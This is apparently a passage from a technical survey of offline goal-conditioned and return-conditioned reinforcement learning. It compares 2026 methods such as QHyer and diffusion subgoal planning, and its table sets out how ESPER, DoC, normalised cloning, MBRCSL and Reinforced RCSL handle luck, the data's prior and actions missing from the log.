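#### Comparisons from 2026

*QHyer* (2026) conditions the policy on an estimated value instead of the recorded return. In a task that rewards only success, all failed attempts have the same return, so those that made useful progress can't be told apart by return from those that didn't. In an illustration on a medium AntMaze task, QHyer and IQL both reached the goal, but one illustration is weak evidence about their success rates.

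Other comparisons use OGBench datasets made of short trajectories, which a learner has to combine to reach distant goals. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that three existing goal-reaching methods lost 18.6%, 19.1% and 36.9% of their performance on average when they had to combine trajectories, while the method it proposes lost 1.1%.

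*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates intermediate goals and uses guidance to make them depend more strongly on the final goal. The method performed best or nearly best on several tasks, including the giant ant maze, but the paper does not claim the method can replace bootstrapping everywhere. Sobolev bootstrapping addresses a different weakness, a policy that responds too little to its goal. These studies changed the length of the recordings or the method, but they did not change how varied the demonstrator's actions were.

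### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on why the learner makes bad choices. The table compares the methods for a learner with enough examples of every relevant action.

| Method | Luck | Data's prior | Missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPER | Corrects it | Helps if different actions get different clusters | No |
| DoC | Corrects it | Helps by choosing latents with high estimated value | No |
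| Normalised cloning | Only if the outcome is the real objective | Removes it if the candidates are varied | No |
| MBRCSL | No | Helps in deterministic tasks | Adds imagined trajectories |
| Reinforced RCSL | Can make it worse | Helps in deterministic tasks | Uses the best return from each state |

The last two methods can overcome the data's prior in deterministic tasks because requesting the highest return excludes every action that never led to it. A single recorded success can outweigh hundreds of ordinary choices, although a neural network usually needs more than one example.

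None of these methods can reliably evaluate an action that is absent from the log. ESPER, DoC and Reinforced RCSL learn to reproduce recorded actions, and normalised cloning has no valid score for a missing one. MBRCSL is a partial exception, because its model can predict the result of any action, and the prediction may be accurate if the log contains the same action in similar situations. But the clone would not propose the missing action, so the engineer would have to add it to the imagined trajectories, and could not use the log to check the prediction. If the driver never waited at any junction, the engineer would need new recordings of waiting, from a noisier demonstrator or from practice.
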